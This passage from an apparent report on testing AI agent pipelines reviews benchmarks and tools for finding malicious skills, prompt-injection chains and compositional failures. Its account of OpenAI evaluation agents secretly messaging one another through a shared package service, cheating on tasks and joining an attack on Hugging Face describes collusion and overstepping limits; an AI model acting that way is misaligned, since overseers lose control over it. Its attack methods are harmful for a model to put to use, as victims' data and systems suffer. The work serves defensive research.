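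In an extreme case, the formula's estimate can be far too high. Suppose 300 threats are visible only in the files, 40 only in a run, and one in both, and each method finds every threat it can. Together the methods find all 341 threats, but the formula gives 301 × 41 / 1, or 12,341.

The formula can also underestimate the number of threats. If both methods find the same 100 crude threats and miss the same 500 subtle ones, the formula gives a total of 100 × 100 / 100 = 100, and the firm would conclude that it had found them all.

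False alarms also distort the estimate. If all 33 of the skills that only detonation flagged were harmless, the second catch would shrink to 11, all of them also in the first. The estimate would then fall from 1,212 to 303, which would imply that no threats were missed. If instead half of the 292 flags from static analysis alone were wrong, the estimate would be 628. Without a precision figure, there is no way to choose between these estimates.

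The hand review is the better evidence of the two, but the reviewers worked by reading files. They would have had trouble recognising a threat that appears only when the skill runs, such as one where a remote server sends the harmful part later. Their result is therefore most informative about threats that static analysis is also good at finding.

For exposure, the formula gives about 4,536 skills, compared with the 3,339 that the two phases flagged, but this estimate is even less meaningful. Pandey and colleagues argue that the phases aren't two imperfect measurements of one property. Which phase finds more depends on the type of exposure, whereas one phase would probably find more of every type if both measured the same property.

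A firm can't use the overlap between two methods to work out how many faults remain, because a small overlap could mean that many faults are still hidden, that the methods find different kinds of faults, or that one of them raises false alarms.

### Tests in which somebody knows the answer

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by building the attacks themselves, so they know what there is to find. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. Ten of the malicious skills came from a public marketplace, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular skills. The user's request is always ordinary, such as editing a document.

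The researchers first ran static scanners on the skills. The best scanner from outside the project flagged 50 of the 91 malicious tasks and wrongly flagged 4 of the 50 harmless ones. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, flagged none. The researchers' own scanner, a language model with a prompt based on known and plausible attacks on agents, flagged 80 of the malicious tasks and only 2 of the harmless ones. This suggests that reading the skills can reveal far more than most scanners detect. But the people who wrote that prompt had also designed most of the attacks, so the scanner might do worse on attacks by someone else.

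When agents then carried out the tasks, the attacks succeeded in 17 to 75 of the 91, depending on the model and the software around it. With GPT-5.4-mini and a minimal set of tools, 43 succeeded. In the other 48 tasks, the attack was never triggered or left no evidence. All 91 skills were malicious, so a firm that ran each once in this setup and trusted the clean runs would have accepted 48 of them. With the same model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, the number of clean runs fell to 25 because the agent followed more of each skill's instructions.

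A tester who records only successful attacks can also miss malicious skills when the model is cautious. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly blocked or refused 56 of the attacks, while 33 succeeded. The refused attacks did no harm, but the refusals are still useful to someone looking for malicious skills.

Zhuang and colleagues give only totals for each method, so it is unclear how many of the 41 tasks that the best outside scanner missed were among those where the attack succeeded. Running the skills might have caught nearly all of them or very few.

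*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the results attack by attack. The researchers altered real MCP servers to behave maliciously and recorded what happened when an agent used them. An attack took effect in 731 of the 1,871 recorded sessions in this comparison. The researchers set Cisco's MCP scanner to apply fixed rules to each server's list of advertised tools. It flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the others, so its warnings were almost no help in telling the two groups apart.

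The main reason is that the scanner reads only the tools a server advertises. Of the 82 malicious versions, 52 changed the server's behaviour but not its advertised tools, so no set of rules for reading the advertisement could have found them. A reviewer with the server's code might have, so this is a failure of one narrow kind of static analysis. Pandey and colleagues found a similar weakness in skills' declarations. Only 770 skills listed any tools to be used without asking permission, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do.

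The same comparison tested Falco, a widely used runtime rule engine that watches a computer's low-level activity. Falco failed in the opposite way, flagging every attack but also every harmless session. Its standard rules are meant for servers, where programs rarely open a command shell, but the agent in these tests did so constantly.

The activity log did contain enough information to detect the attacks. A small language model that King and colleagues trained on such logs flagged 98.1% of the attack sessions and 2.6% of the others. The scanner and Falco both show that a method can seem useless when the tool scans the wrong place or has the wrong rules. A firm that tried only Falco might wrongly conclude that monitoring its agents as they run is pointless.

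These data can also be used to test capture-recapture, because the true number of attacks is known. The scanner flagged 116 of the 731 attack sessions. One trained detector, which used records of the agent's messages and of the computer's activity, flagged 674, including 108 of those 116. The formula gives 116 × 674 / 108, or about 724, which is very close to 731. Pairing the scanner with each of the other three detectors gives 723, 733 and 827.

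This success depended heavily on the test conditions. Three of the detectors found over 90% of the attacks, so there was little left to estimate. The calculation also leaves out all false alarms, which requires already knowing which flags are false. A security team without that knowledge would have to count every flag. At the reported rates, the scanner would add about 186 false alarms and the first detector about 43. If these two sets of false alarms overlapped only by chance, in about seven sessions, the formula would estimate roughly 1,880 attacks instead of 731.

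False alarms on that scale are common. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined skills from 13 public sources, trained detectors on some sources and tested them on others. Their best detector recognised 95.6% of the malicious skills from unfamiliar sources but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. The ready-made scanners they tried raised fewer false alarms only by missing many more malicious skills.

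A component scanner also cannot examine the invented firm's doctored invoice in advance, because it arrives by email after every component has passed its checks. About half of the full collection that King and colleagues built consists of sessions in which an attack would similarly come through a file, a web page, the agent's memory or the user's request. To find weaknesses to such attacks, the firm still has to analyse the whole design or send the assistant a doctored invoice.

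### A comparison that would settle the question

Austin, Elder and their colleagues applied both methods to complete systems, but nobody knew how many faults the systems contained, and the methods did not get equal effort. AgentTrap and the study of altered MCP servers used known faults, but they tested scanners and detectors on one component or session at a time. A decisive comparison would give both methods the same budget on one pipeline with known faults.

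As a test case, an outside group could build, say, 40 faults into a copy of the firm's assistant. Some would be in the harness, such as a spending limit that ignores the currency. Others would be in the permissions, add-ons, standing instructions and memory, and a few would need several parts to act together. The group would also include harmless features that look suspicious, to measure false alarms. Before testing began, it would decide what counts as one fault and how much money each could cost the firm, to avoid the arguments about counting and severity that followed the OpenMRS results.

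One team would then spend 80 hours analysing the pipeline's design without running it, while another spent 80 hours attacking the pipeline. Both teams would have the same documents, the same computing budget and similarly experienced members, and they would not talk to each other. The experiment would need several pairs of teams, because with only one pair, a single gifted tester could decide the result.

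The comparison also needs teams that use the same method. If two red teams working separately share as few findings as a red team and a team of analysts do, the small overlap is due to chance, and a second red team would help the firm as much as the analysts would. If two red teams find mostly the same faults while the analysts find others, the firm should spend its next 80 hours on analysis.

Planted faults are unavoidably limited to those somebody thought of. The organisers could reduce this weakness by including faults from real incidents and by separately counting any genuine faults the teams found by accident.

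## Do the failures lie in the parts or in their combination?

Scanning every add-on, reviewing every prompt and attacking one boundary at a time all examine the parts of a pipeline. If the failures lie in the parts, a firm that does enough of this work will find most of them. But some harmful outcomes appear only when parts that each pass their own checks work together. These are called compositional failures, and a team that tests each part separately will miss them, however careful it is.

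### Two permissions and one leak

Suppose the invented firm adds two more agents. The payroll agent can read salaries but cannot contact anyone outside the firm, and the correspondence agent can email outsiders but cannot open the payroll files. A reviewer who examines either agent alone will correctly conclude that it cannot leak a salary. But once the payroll agent can pass text to the correspondence agent, the two together can send a salary to someone outside the firm.

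*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a theorem about such cases. Its model consists of capabilities and rules stating which capabilities together produce another. Let u₁ be reading payroll, u₂ sending outside mail and f the forbidden leak, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything reachable by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure does not contain f.

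- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, so the payroll agent is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so the correspondence agent is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so the pair is not.

This counterexample is the whole proof. It works because the rule requires more than one precondition to hold at once. If every rule had a single precondition, one of the two agents could already reach alone anything they could reach together.

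The theorem shows that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, but it does not show how often real pipelines contain a dangerous rule of this kind. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is old, since security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges. He also examined 900 recorded tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This figure does not measure unsafe outcomes, because such a step can be harmless, as when a travel assistant needs both a flight and a hotel before it can issue an itinerary. Replications on two further benchmarks were still pending.

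Despite the theorem, a firm that knows the rules can still analyse these failures by pooling the capabilities of all its agents and computing one closure, which takes a computer little time. Writing down the rules is harder, because somebody has to realise that payroll access and outside mail together allow a leak. The calculation can also raise false alarms, because it reports the leak even if no text can pass between the two agents.

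### Updates that pass alone and fail together

Researchers have to test the parts separately and then together to learn whether such failures occur in practice. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that update their own memory, instructions, skills and tools from experience. In its illustration of the danger, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and another adds a bank account to those the group can use. Bob can use the account only if both updates are made.

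The researchers generated updates with existing self-improvement methods, without an attacker. For each user request, they took two updates to different components and ran four configurations.

| Configuration | First update | Second update | What the researchers required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Off | Off | Safe behaviour |
| 10 | On | Off | Safe behaviour, and the task still works |
| 01 | Off | On | Safe behaviour, and the task still works |
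| 11 | On | On | Nothing; unsafe behaviour here counts as a compositional failure |

A case was eligible only if it met the conditions in the first three rows. The researchers also inspected tool calls and their effects for evidence that the two updates caused the violation together. For three updates, they ran all eight configurations and accepted a case only if the seven with fewer than three updates were safe and useful. A failure with all three therefore could not come from any single update or pair.

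| Benchmark | Pairs tried | Eligible pairs | Failures | Eligible triples | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking only) | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.01%) | 138 | 15 (10.87%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.18%) | Too few to analyse | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.53%) | 578 | 3 (0.52%) |

So compositional failures occur in running agents without anyone trying to cause them, and some need three updates. The percentages are much less informative, because Zhang and colleagues did not set out to estimate how common the failures are in deployed systems, and they used only one model, Qwen3-32B, which is old by late-2026 standards. Two failures in eleven cases are also compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%.

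The AgentDojo cases are also very similar to one another. The researchers used 60 versions of a single request, a refund calculation, with a pool of eleven updates. Only one of the eleven was a tool, and every case included it. The 22 failures may therefore be a few interactions recurring under different wordings. Agent Security Bench covered ten occupations, from law to system administration, and its rate was about a ninth as high.

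Some of the failures may also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. An update that causes a violation on its own in one run out of ten would usually pass a single check, and a later violation might then be mistaken for an effect of the combination. Their inspection of the tool calls reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

On AgentDojo, the researchers excluded 443 of the 600 pairs because the original agent was unsafe, or because one of the updates alone was unsafe or spoiled the task. These reasons are not counted separately, so nobody can calculate what share of all the unsafe behaviour was compositional. But a team that tested only combinations would have had to sort through many ordinary faults first.

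### Why nobody can test every combination

Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for the number of combinations. It counts every way of choosing one state (a memory note, an instruction or a tool, for example) from each of at least two component types. If there are three types with n states each, the number is

3n² + n³.

A pipeline with 20 memory notes, 20 instructions or skills and 20 tools has 1,200 pairs (3 × 400) and 8,000 triples of items of different kinds, or 9,200 combinations in total. Adding one more memory note creates 440 new combinations, because the note can occur with any of the 20 instructions or skills, any of the 20 tools, or any of the 400 pairs of the two.

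If one run took two minutes, the firm would need almost 13 days to run a single request once with each of the 9,200 combinations, and about 15 hours more for each new note. The formula also counts at most one state of each type per combination, whereas a real agent may read several memory notes at once. The 60 states have 2⁶⁰ possible subsets, which is more than a billion billion. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which stored experiences that were harmless individually weakened an agent's safety when combined.

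Their own solution is to check combinations only when they arise. A monitor keeps a map of the notes, instructions and tools that might interact. Once every member of a mapped combination is active, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect. With this monitor, 2 of the 22 pairwise failures remained on AgentDojo, neither of the 2 on Agent-SafetyBench and 1 of the 19 on Agent Security Bench. It added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action.

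Retesting the whole harness after each update worked less well, leaving 6, 1 and 5 failures. A retest reveals only the interactions that its test runs happen to trigger. But the comparison favors the monitor, because its safety checker applied the same criteria that the benchmarks used for scoring, and a firm would have to write those criteria itself.

### Skills that had each passed a scan

Third-party add-ons can also cause failures when combined. In *CoSA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agent skills from a public marketplace that had each passed a static security scan. They chose combinations that looked likely to conflict and wrote 60 requests that named the skills to use. The agent handled each request once with the full combination and once with only one skill from it. It broke the task's policy in 41 of 60 runs with the combinations and in 5 of 60 with single skills.

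In both conditions the agent completed 55 of the 60 tasks, so a tester who checked only task completion would have seen no difference. In one recruiting task, the first skill assessed a candidate, the second recommended a next step and the third could change the applicant database. The agent treated the recommendation as permission and moved the candidate to a final interview without authorisation. The firm's payment agent could make the same mistake if it treated the note "matches the purchase order" as approval to pay. In other cases, a summary carried confidential details into a document that another skill then sent out.

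The 41 violations show how such conflicts happen, but not how often, because Zheng and colleagues selected the combinations and told the agent to use them. Their larger experiment is closer to normal use because the agents chose their own skills. It covers 288 office tasks, five models and three harnesses, and compares the original collection of skills with a version to which an attacker had added two or three skills. Each added skill had an ordinary business purpose and passed the scan, and the attacker changed no existing skill or permission.

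Policy violations rose from 1,513 of 4,320 runs (35.02%) before the attack to 2,525 of 4,320 (58.45%) after it. They rose with every model in every harness. The increase was smallest with GPT-5.6, which still broke policy in roughly a third of its runs after the attack. The 35% baseline includes violations from any cause, so it is not a rate of compositional failure.

A larger collection of skills isn't more dangerous in itself. In one harness, OpenClaw, the violation rate fell from 31.94% to 26.39% when the researchers added random ordinary skills. It rose to 43.40% when they added skills chosen at random from the attacker's candidates, and to 54.24% when they added the attacker's selected set. Each random result comes from a single draw, so the fall may be chance, but the contrast suggests that the content of the added skills caused the rise.

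It is less clear that the parts were safe. "Individually cleared" here means that a package passed a scan, and AgentTrap showed that ordinary scanners miss many malicious skills. The attacker designed these additions to create conflicts, so a better check of each skill might have caught some of them. A scanner that looks for risky relationships between skills also failed to notice the change, reporting one serious alert for each collection before the attack and the same alert afterward.

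Zheng and colleagues also built a guard that acts on the whole workflow. Before an agent sends data, makes a lasting change or runs code, the guard checks where the information came from, who may receive it and whether anyone has authorised that specific action on that target. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a language model interprets the ambiguous ones. Like Leveson's constraints, the guard applies to the system's effects, whichever part caused them.

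With the guard in place, violations on recruiting tasks in OpenClaw fell from 235 of 360 runs (65.28%) to 24 of 360 (6.67%). Completion of harmless versions of the tasks barely changed, from 66.67% to 65.00%. Blocking accounts for only part of the fall, because the agent never produced a risky action in 221 of the guarded runs. It produced one in the other 139, and the guard stopped 115 of those (83%), which is a better measure of its blocking than the overall fall. With one model, Qwen3.6, the guarded runs had no violations, but the guard had blocked only two of them. The researchers left the added skills unchanged, so the result does not show how well the guard would work against an attacker who had studied it.

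### The case for testing small combinations

Firms that cannot test everything may not need to if most failures involve only a few parts. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found this pattern in ordinary software. They counted how many conditions had to hold at once for each failure to occur. For example, the number is two if a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the timer is set to 20 minutes.

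One study analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical-device recalls with enough detail, tests of all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of the failures took one or two conditions to trigger, and none took more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency, calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends testing all combinations of up to four to six factors, but cautions that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

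The method needs relatively few tests because each one covers many combinations at once. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs of 10 values each, which has 10²⁰ possible settings. There are 4,845 ways to choose four inputs and 10,000 ways to set them, which gives 48,450,000 four-way combinations. Each test covers 4,845 of these, so around 20,000 well-chosen tests could cover them all.

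A set of tests chosen in this way is called a covering array. The smallest useful example has three components that are each either updated or not. There are eight configurations, but these four include every pair of settings:

| Test | Memory update | Prompt update | Tool update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

The tests in the table would miss the 18 three-way failures that Zhang and colleagues found, because those failures appear only when all three updates are on and no test includes all three.

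For the pipeline with 20 states of each type, a covering array can include all 1,200 pairs in 441 runs, but those runs would contain only about 380 of the 8,000 triples, or less than 5%. Covering every triple would take at least 8,000 runs, so a covering array doesn't reduce the number of runs when there are only three types of component and a failure depends on all three.

### Whether the pattern holds for agents

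The known compositional failures of agents are compatible with the interaction rule, since Zhang and colleagues produced theirs with only two or three updates. But they never tested more than three, so their results are not evidence that larger interactions are rare. On AgentDojo, the failure rate was also not much lower for eligible triples than for eligible pairs.

Kuhn and colleagues state that their method works best when each input has few possible values and the order of events does not matter. Agents do not meet these conditions. When an input has many possible values, a tester groups those that the program should treat alike. This is reasonable for the firm's payment limit, because the code treats 3,000 and 4,000 euros the same. It is much less reasonable for an instruction hidden in an invoice, because a small change of wording may decide whether the model follows the instruction.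 Order also matters in the month-long attack through memory, which works only if the false note arrives before the genuine invoice.

A covering array is also only reliable if a faulty pair of components fails regardless of which other components are switched on. An experiment in *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) suggests that, in agents, a third component may hide the fault.

The researchers ran all 32 on/off combinations of five agent components on question-answering tasks with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In the first set of runs, every combination that added other components to tool use scored lower than tool use alone. The scores measure accuracy, not safety, but they show that adding a component can change how well the others work. A similar effect may explain why violations fell when Zheng and colleagues added random skills.

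In the same experiment, tool use alone averaged 0.233 over ten repetitions and all five components together averaged 0.177, but the full set still did better in two of the ten. Comparing 16 configurations took 16,000 evaluations. Because results vary randomly between runs, a firm that tests combinations has to repeat each one, which uses up some of the tests that a covering array saves.

Kuhn and colleagues also counted failures that people ran into during development and use, not failures an attacker had searched for, so a method that catches 97% of accidental faults may protect much less against theft. Testing of other machine-learning systems has a related gap. According to *TestifAI* (2026), combinatorial testing assumes that most failures involve few factors, and predicting a model's behaviour under larger combinations remains the challenge.

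Covering arrays are still useful for the parts of a pipeline that resemble ordinary settings, such as whether memory is on, which tools are connected and whether a clerk is available. Six configurations can cover every pair of values for ten on/off settings. If the firm ran each one 20 times, it would need 120 runs, compared with 20,480 for all 1,024 configurations. It would have to look for dangerous wordings and sequences by other means.

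### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

A covering array can include only the connections that somebody has listed. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with many agents that it intended to keep apart. Each agent could install software through a shared internal service, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages for one another.

Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate how a group of AI agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Together they reached milestones that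 none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a similar explanation: the agents pooled work and computing power across separate evaluations. The company was less effective at combining its own information. One team had noticed the messages in late May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July.

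This failure was only partly compositional, because some of the parts would have failed a strict check. Many agents had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the others, and OpenAI lists cheating and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes. Tests of single agents could have revealed both tendencies, but not what hundreds of agents would do with a shared message board.

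Wijk and colleagues' investigation missed a small fraction of the communication, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a separate summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the investigation's scope.

A diagram of the intended connections would have shown no link between these agents. A data-flow graph could have shown one if it recorded the package service as somewhere agents can both write and read. The firm's red team can look for such links by giving one of its planted secrets to a single agent and checking whether the secret reaches another agent that should have no contact with the first. The team cannot do this for agents that belong to merchants or to the PDF vendor. Reid and colleagues warn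 that interactions across such boundaries can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

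## Can a map of the system direct the attacks?

Nobody can test every combination of a pipeline's parts, so a red team might use a graph from static analysis to choose which ones to try. If that works, the team would find faults it would otherwise miss, and the analysts would use its findings to correct the graph.

Wang and colleagues proposed using AgentFlow's graphs to direct attacks. Static analysis would identify the risky paths. Directed fuzzing, which aims its inputs at a chosen place in a program, would then check which of those paths an attacker can exploit. They left the fuzzing to future work, but other groups have built systems that combine the two methods.

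### From single tools to harmful paths

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta for testing personal agents, which carry out tasks for a user across services such as mail, calendars and payments. The system searches for cases where a harmless request leads to harm. In one case, a user asked for a summary of a billing dispute, and the agent posted the customer's details in a channel that an outside collections company could read.

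A language model first reads each tool's description and records the tool's preconditions (what it needs before it can run), its effects (the information or changes it produces) and its possible harms, which come from a list of ten that includes data leaks and economic loss. A file-sharing tool, for instance, needs an existing document, a recipient and an account with permission to change the sharing settings. Its effect is that the recipient can open the document, and the possible harm is that the wrong person reads it.

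The model then compares effects with preconditions and draws an edge from one tool to another wherever an effect of the first can meet a precondition of the second. If E₁ is the set of the first tool's effects, P₂ the set of the second tool's preconditions, and R the set of all effect–precondition pairs that the model judges to match, the edge exists when

(E₁ × P₂) ∩ R ≠ ∅.

Creating a document meets the sharing tool's need for one, so the graph has an edge between those two tools. Reading a document doesn't give anyone permission to change its settings, so it doesn't meet a tool's need for that permission. The graph for 914 tools from 30 services has 29,367 edges, about 3.5% of possible edges. Meeting one precondition is enough for an edge, so the second tool may still lack other things it needs.

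To find an attack, X-AgentRed picks a harm and a tool that could cause it, then walks backwards from that tool along the edges, choosing a random predecessor at each step. Every path found this way ends at a potentially harmful tool, while a forward walk might end at a harmless calendar lookup.

The path is only a list of tools, so the model next writes a scenario around it. The scenario includes a harmless request, the starting contents of the services and a condition that could make the task go wrong. It must also leave the agent a safe way to complete the task. The agent under test receives the request but isn't told which harm the testers are looking for. The attacking model plays the user and adapts its follow-up messages to the agent's answers until harm occurs or the turns run out.

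X-AgentRed uses the outcome to choose later paths. It keeps the steps that caused harm and replaces the others with neighbouring tools on the graph. On one harmful path, the agent read a meeting note, then located and unlocked a company vehicle. In a variant that looked up the note differently, the agent unlocked an unattended vehicle in a public garage.

If something blocks the path, X-AgentRed looks for the missing precondition, corrects the graph and rebuilds the earlier steps. A task about a company's treasury failed at first because a database query needed an authenticated data source. After X-AgentRed added the missing steps, the agent posted the company's holdings to a channel with 214 members.

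At the invented firm, a walk might start from the tool that replies to merchants, which could leak a competitor's prices. A reply needs text, which the drive search can supply, and the search needs an order number, which the PDF reader can supply. The attack follows these steps in reverse, PDF reader → drive search → reply. In the attack scenario, a merchant asks which price the firm applied to his invoice, and the file with the answer also lists two competitors' prices. If the assistant leaks them, the team can try the same leak through the memory instead of the drive. If the harness rejects the reply because the merchant isn't in the supplier register, the team adds that precondition to the graph and tries again with a registered merchant.

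### How much harm X-AgentRed found

Jung and colleagues generated 250 scenarios for each of four models, in five rounds of 50. Claude Opus 4.8 planned the attacks and also simulated the tools' responses. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged each run. A scenario counted as harmful only if both judges found that the harm was real, that its cause was plausible, and that the user had made only harmless requests.

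The researchers compared X-AgentRed with two systems in which a language model proposes the attacks without such a graph. STAC assembles harmful chains from tool calls that look harmless individually, and TRACE splits a harmful task into subtasks. The last column shows what X-AgentRed's rate would be if one judge's verdict were enough.

| Model under test | TRACE | STAC | X-AgentRed | X-AgentRed, either judge |
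|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% | 14.0% | 19.6% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.0% | 12.4% | 31.6% | 60.8% |
| Average | 2.7% | 10.5% | 19.2% | 43.1% |

X-AgentRed also reached more of the system. On average, its runs against each model used 41.5% of the 914 tools at least once, compared with 13.9% for STAC and 23.7% for TRACE.

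These results fit the idea that a map helps, but they don't show how much of the lead comes from the map. Jung and colleagues did not give the three systems equal effort. X-AgentRed adapted its scenarios to each model, while STAC used the same 250 scenarios for all four models, and TRACE's paths had only two tools by design. Feedback explains only part of the lead, since X-AgentRed averaged 16.5% in its first round, before it had received any feedback. But no version of X-AgentRed ran without the graph, so its longer paths or its follow-up messages might explain the rest. The follow-up messages seem to matter a lot, because the judges found evidence of harm in the opening turn in only 1.1% of scenarios.

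The feedback had a mixed effect. Widened paths led to harm in 27.7% of cases and repaired ones in 15.5%, compared with 18.0% for new random walks. Widened paths start from something that already worked, so their higher rate is unsurprising, and several of the successes may exploit the same weakness. The 15.5% is more interesting because the repaired paths had all failed before. The average rate did not rise steadily over the five rounds; it was 24.0% in the second and 20.5% in the last.

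The rates also depend on the judges. Accepting either judge's verdict, instead of requiring both, raises them by 15.2 to 30.4 percentage points. Only one judge's verdict met all the conditions in 239 runs, while both did in 192. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 23.6% of the runs by its own model harmful, and Claude Opus 5 judged 46.0% of the same runs harmful. The researchers read all 192 agreed cases and found no sign that X-AgentRed had succeeded by exploiting the judges, but they do not report doing the same for the disputed cases.

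Each setting ran only once, so the difference between 7.6% and 6.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 (19 scenarios against 15) could easily be chance. Real services might also reject calls that the simulator accepted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could take only 256 tools at a time, so it was not tested on the same system as the others. The rates may not apply to models released since.

### Prompts aimed at dangerous code

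Two other projects provide more direct evidence because they looked for faults in real programs, then removed parts of their own methods to see what each part contributed. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the first, AgentFuzz, on 20 popular open-source agents.

AgentFuzz begins with static analysis much like AgentSecGraph's, tracing back from each dangerous operation in the code through the functions that lead to it. Programmers tend to give functions descriptive names, so a language model can infer from them what a user would have to ask for to reach the operation. If the operation is in a tool called ElasticsearchPermissionCheck, the model writes a prompt that asks for a document search with a permission check.

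AgentFuzz runs each prompt, records which functions the agent used and gives the prompt a score:

score = 0.5 S + 0.5 / x − 0.2 s − 0.1 c

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions used match the intended ones in meaning. The distance x is the number of steps left between the run and the dangerous line. The last two terms count how often AgentFuzz has already selected this prompt (s) and this route (c), so that it doesn't keep returning to the same ones. Until a prompt reaches the dangerous line, distance can add at most half a point, while the rating for meaning can add up to five. The scoring therefore still works where a gap in the graph leaves the distance unknown.

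AgentFuzz then revises the best prompt. If the agent chose the wrong tool, a language model changes the wording. If the agent chose the right tool but a condition in the code stopped it, AgentFuzz calculates an input that meets the condition. For example, the permission check reached its dangerous line only if the text contained "source_doc:", so AgentFuzz added those characters to the prompt.

Using AgentFuzz, Liu and colleagues started with 828 dangerous places and confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in 14 agents, with no false alarms. They could exploit all 34, although 14 required tricks to get past the model's safeguards. LLMSmith, an earlier static analysis tool, reported 342 vulnerabilities in the same agents, of which 10 were real. The attack stage therefore removed the false alarms that make static results laborious to review. The comparison somewhat overstates AgentFuzz's advantage, because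 16 of the 25 vulnerabilities that LLMSmith missed involved operations outside its short list of dangerous ones. With a longer list, LLMSmith might have caught them without any attack.

The analysis helped the attacks too. When the researchers replaced the prompts derived from the code with generic attack prompts, AgentFuzz found 19 vulnerabilities instead of 34, even though its later steps still used the analysis. This test is better evidence that a map helps than the comparison between X-AgentRed and STAC, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

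AgentFuzz also missed at least one vulnerability, which Liu and colleagues found when they reviewed 83 of the places where it had found nothing. The agent stored the attacker's text during one exchange and executed it during the next, but AgentFuzz looks for attacks that need only one prompt. If the same rate held across all the places where AgentFuzz found nothing, it would have missed about ten vulnerabilities, though one case is a weak basis for an estimate.

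*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for such longer attacks by mapping how one tool's output can reach another, either directly or through something stored, such as a file. In one chain, the agent searches the web for a software patch, downloads it, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's web page supply code that the agent executes. ChainFuzzer found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agent applications tested, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. External content triggered 140 of the 365, and this is the kind of attack the invented firm fears from supplier mail. A malicious user's instructions to the agent triggered the rest.

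Without its map of tool chains, ChainFuzzer found only 63 vulnerabilities, the same as the number that needed a single tool, so the reduced version probably could not search for chains at all. This shows that ChainFuzzer depends on its map, but a person without one might still have found some of the other 302.

A map is also not enough by itself. When Wu and colleagues gave agents a first-draft prompt for a known chain, the agents followed the chain in 27.05% of runs. This rose to 95.45% after ChainFuzzer compared the traces with the intended chain and repaired the prompts. Without these repairs, ChainFuzzer would have found 96 vulnerabilities instead of 365.

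Red-teamers can use the same approach to look for attacks that overload an agent. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, which analyses how an agent manages resources and then generates prompts that make the agent use too many of them. The paper reports 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents. At the firm, a similar analysis could identify which step an oversized invoice would stall.

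### From a confirmed attack back to the map

A successful attack can also improve the static analysis. Suppose the firm's red team emails an invoice and later finds the attachment in the results of a drive search. The mail server automatically saves attachments to the shared drive, but nobody had entered this connection in the graph. The analyst adds an edge from the mail to the drive. The graph now shows that anyone with an email address can use every path that starts with a file on the drive, including those that had seemed to require an employee's login.

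Another attack might show that a permission on the map is wrong. If the map lists the bank token as good only for transfers but the team uses it to add a payee, the analyst corrects the entry and the firm asks the bank for a narrower token. Attacks can also resolve uncertain entries. Cui's AgentSecGraph labels a safeguard only as one that "may guard" an operation, because its analysis cannot establish whether the safeguard works. An attack that gets past the safeguard shows that it doesn't, while a failed attack is only partial evidence that it does.

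The third possible product is a new rule for finding the same mistake elsewhere. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) automated this for ordinary software, using past repairs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In one repair, a programmer added a missing check that a request for memory had succeeded. A language model described the mistake and wrote a checker, a small program that searches code for it. KNighter accepted a checker only if it flagged the code from before the repair and passed the code from after it. The checker based on this repair found three new faults of the same kind.

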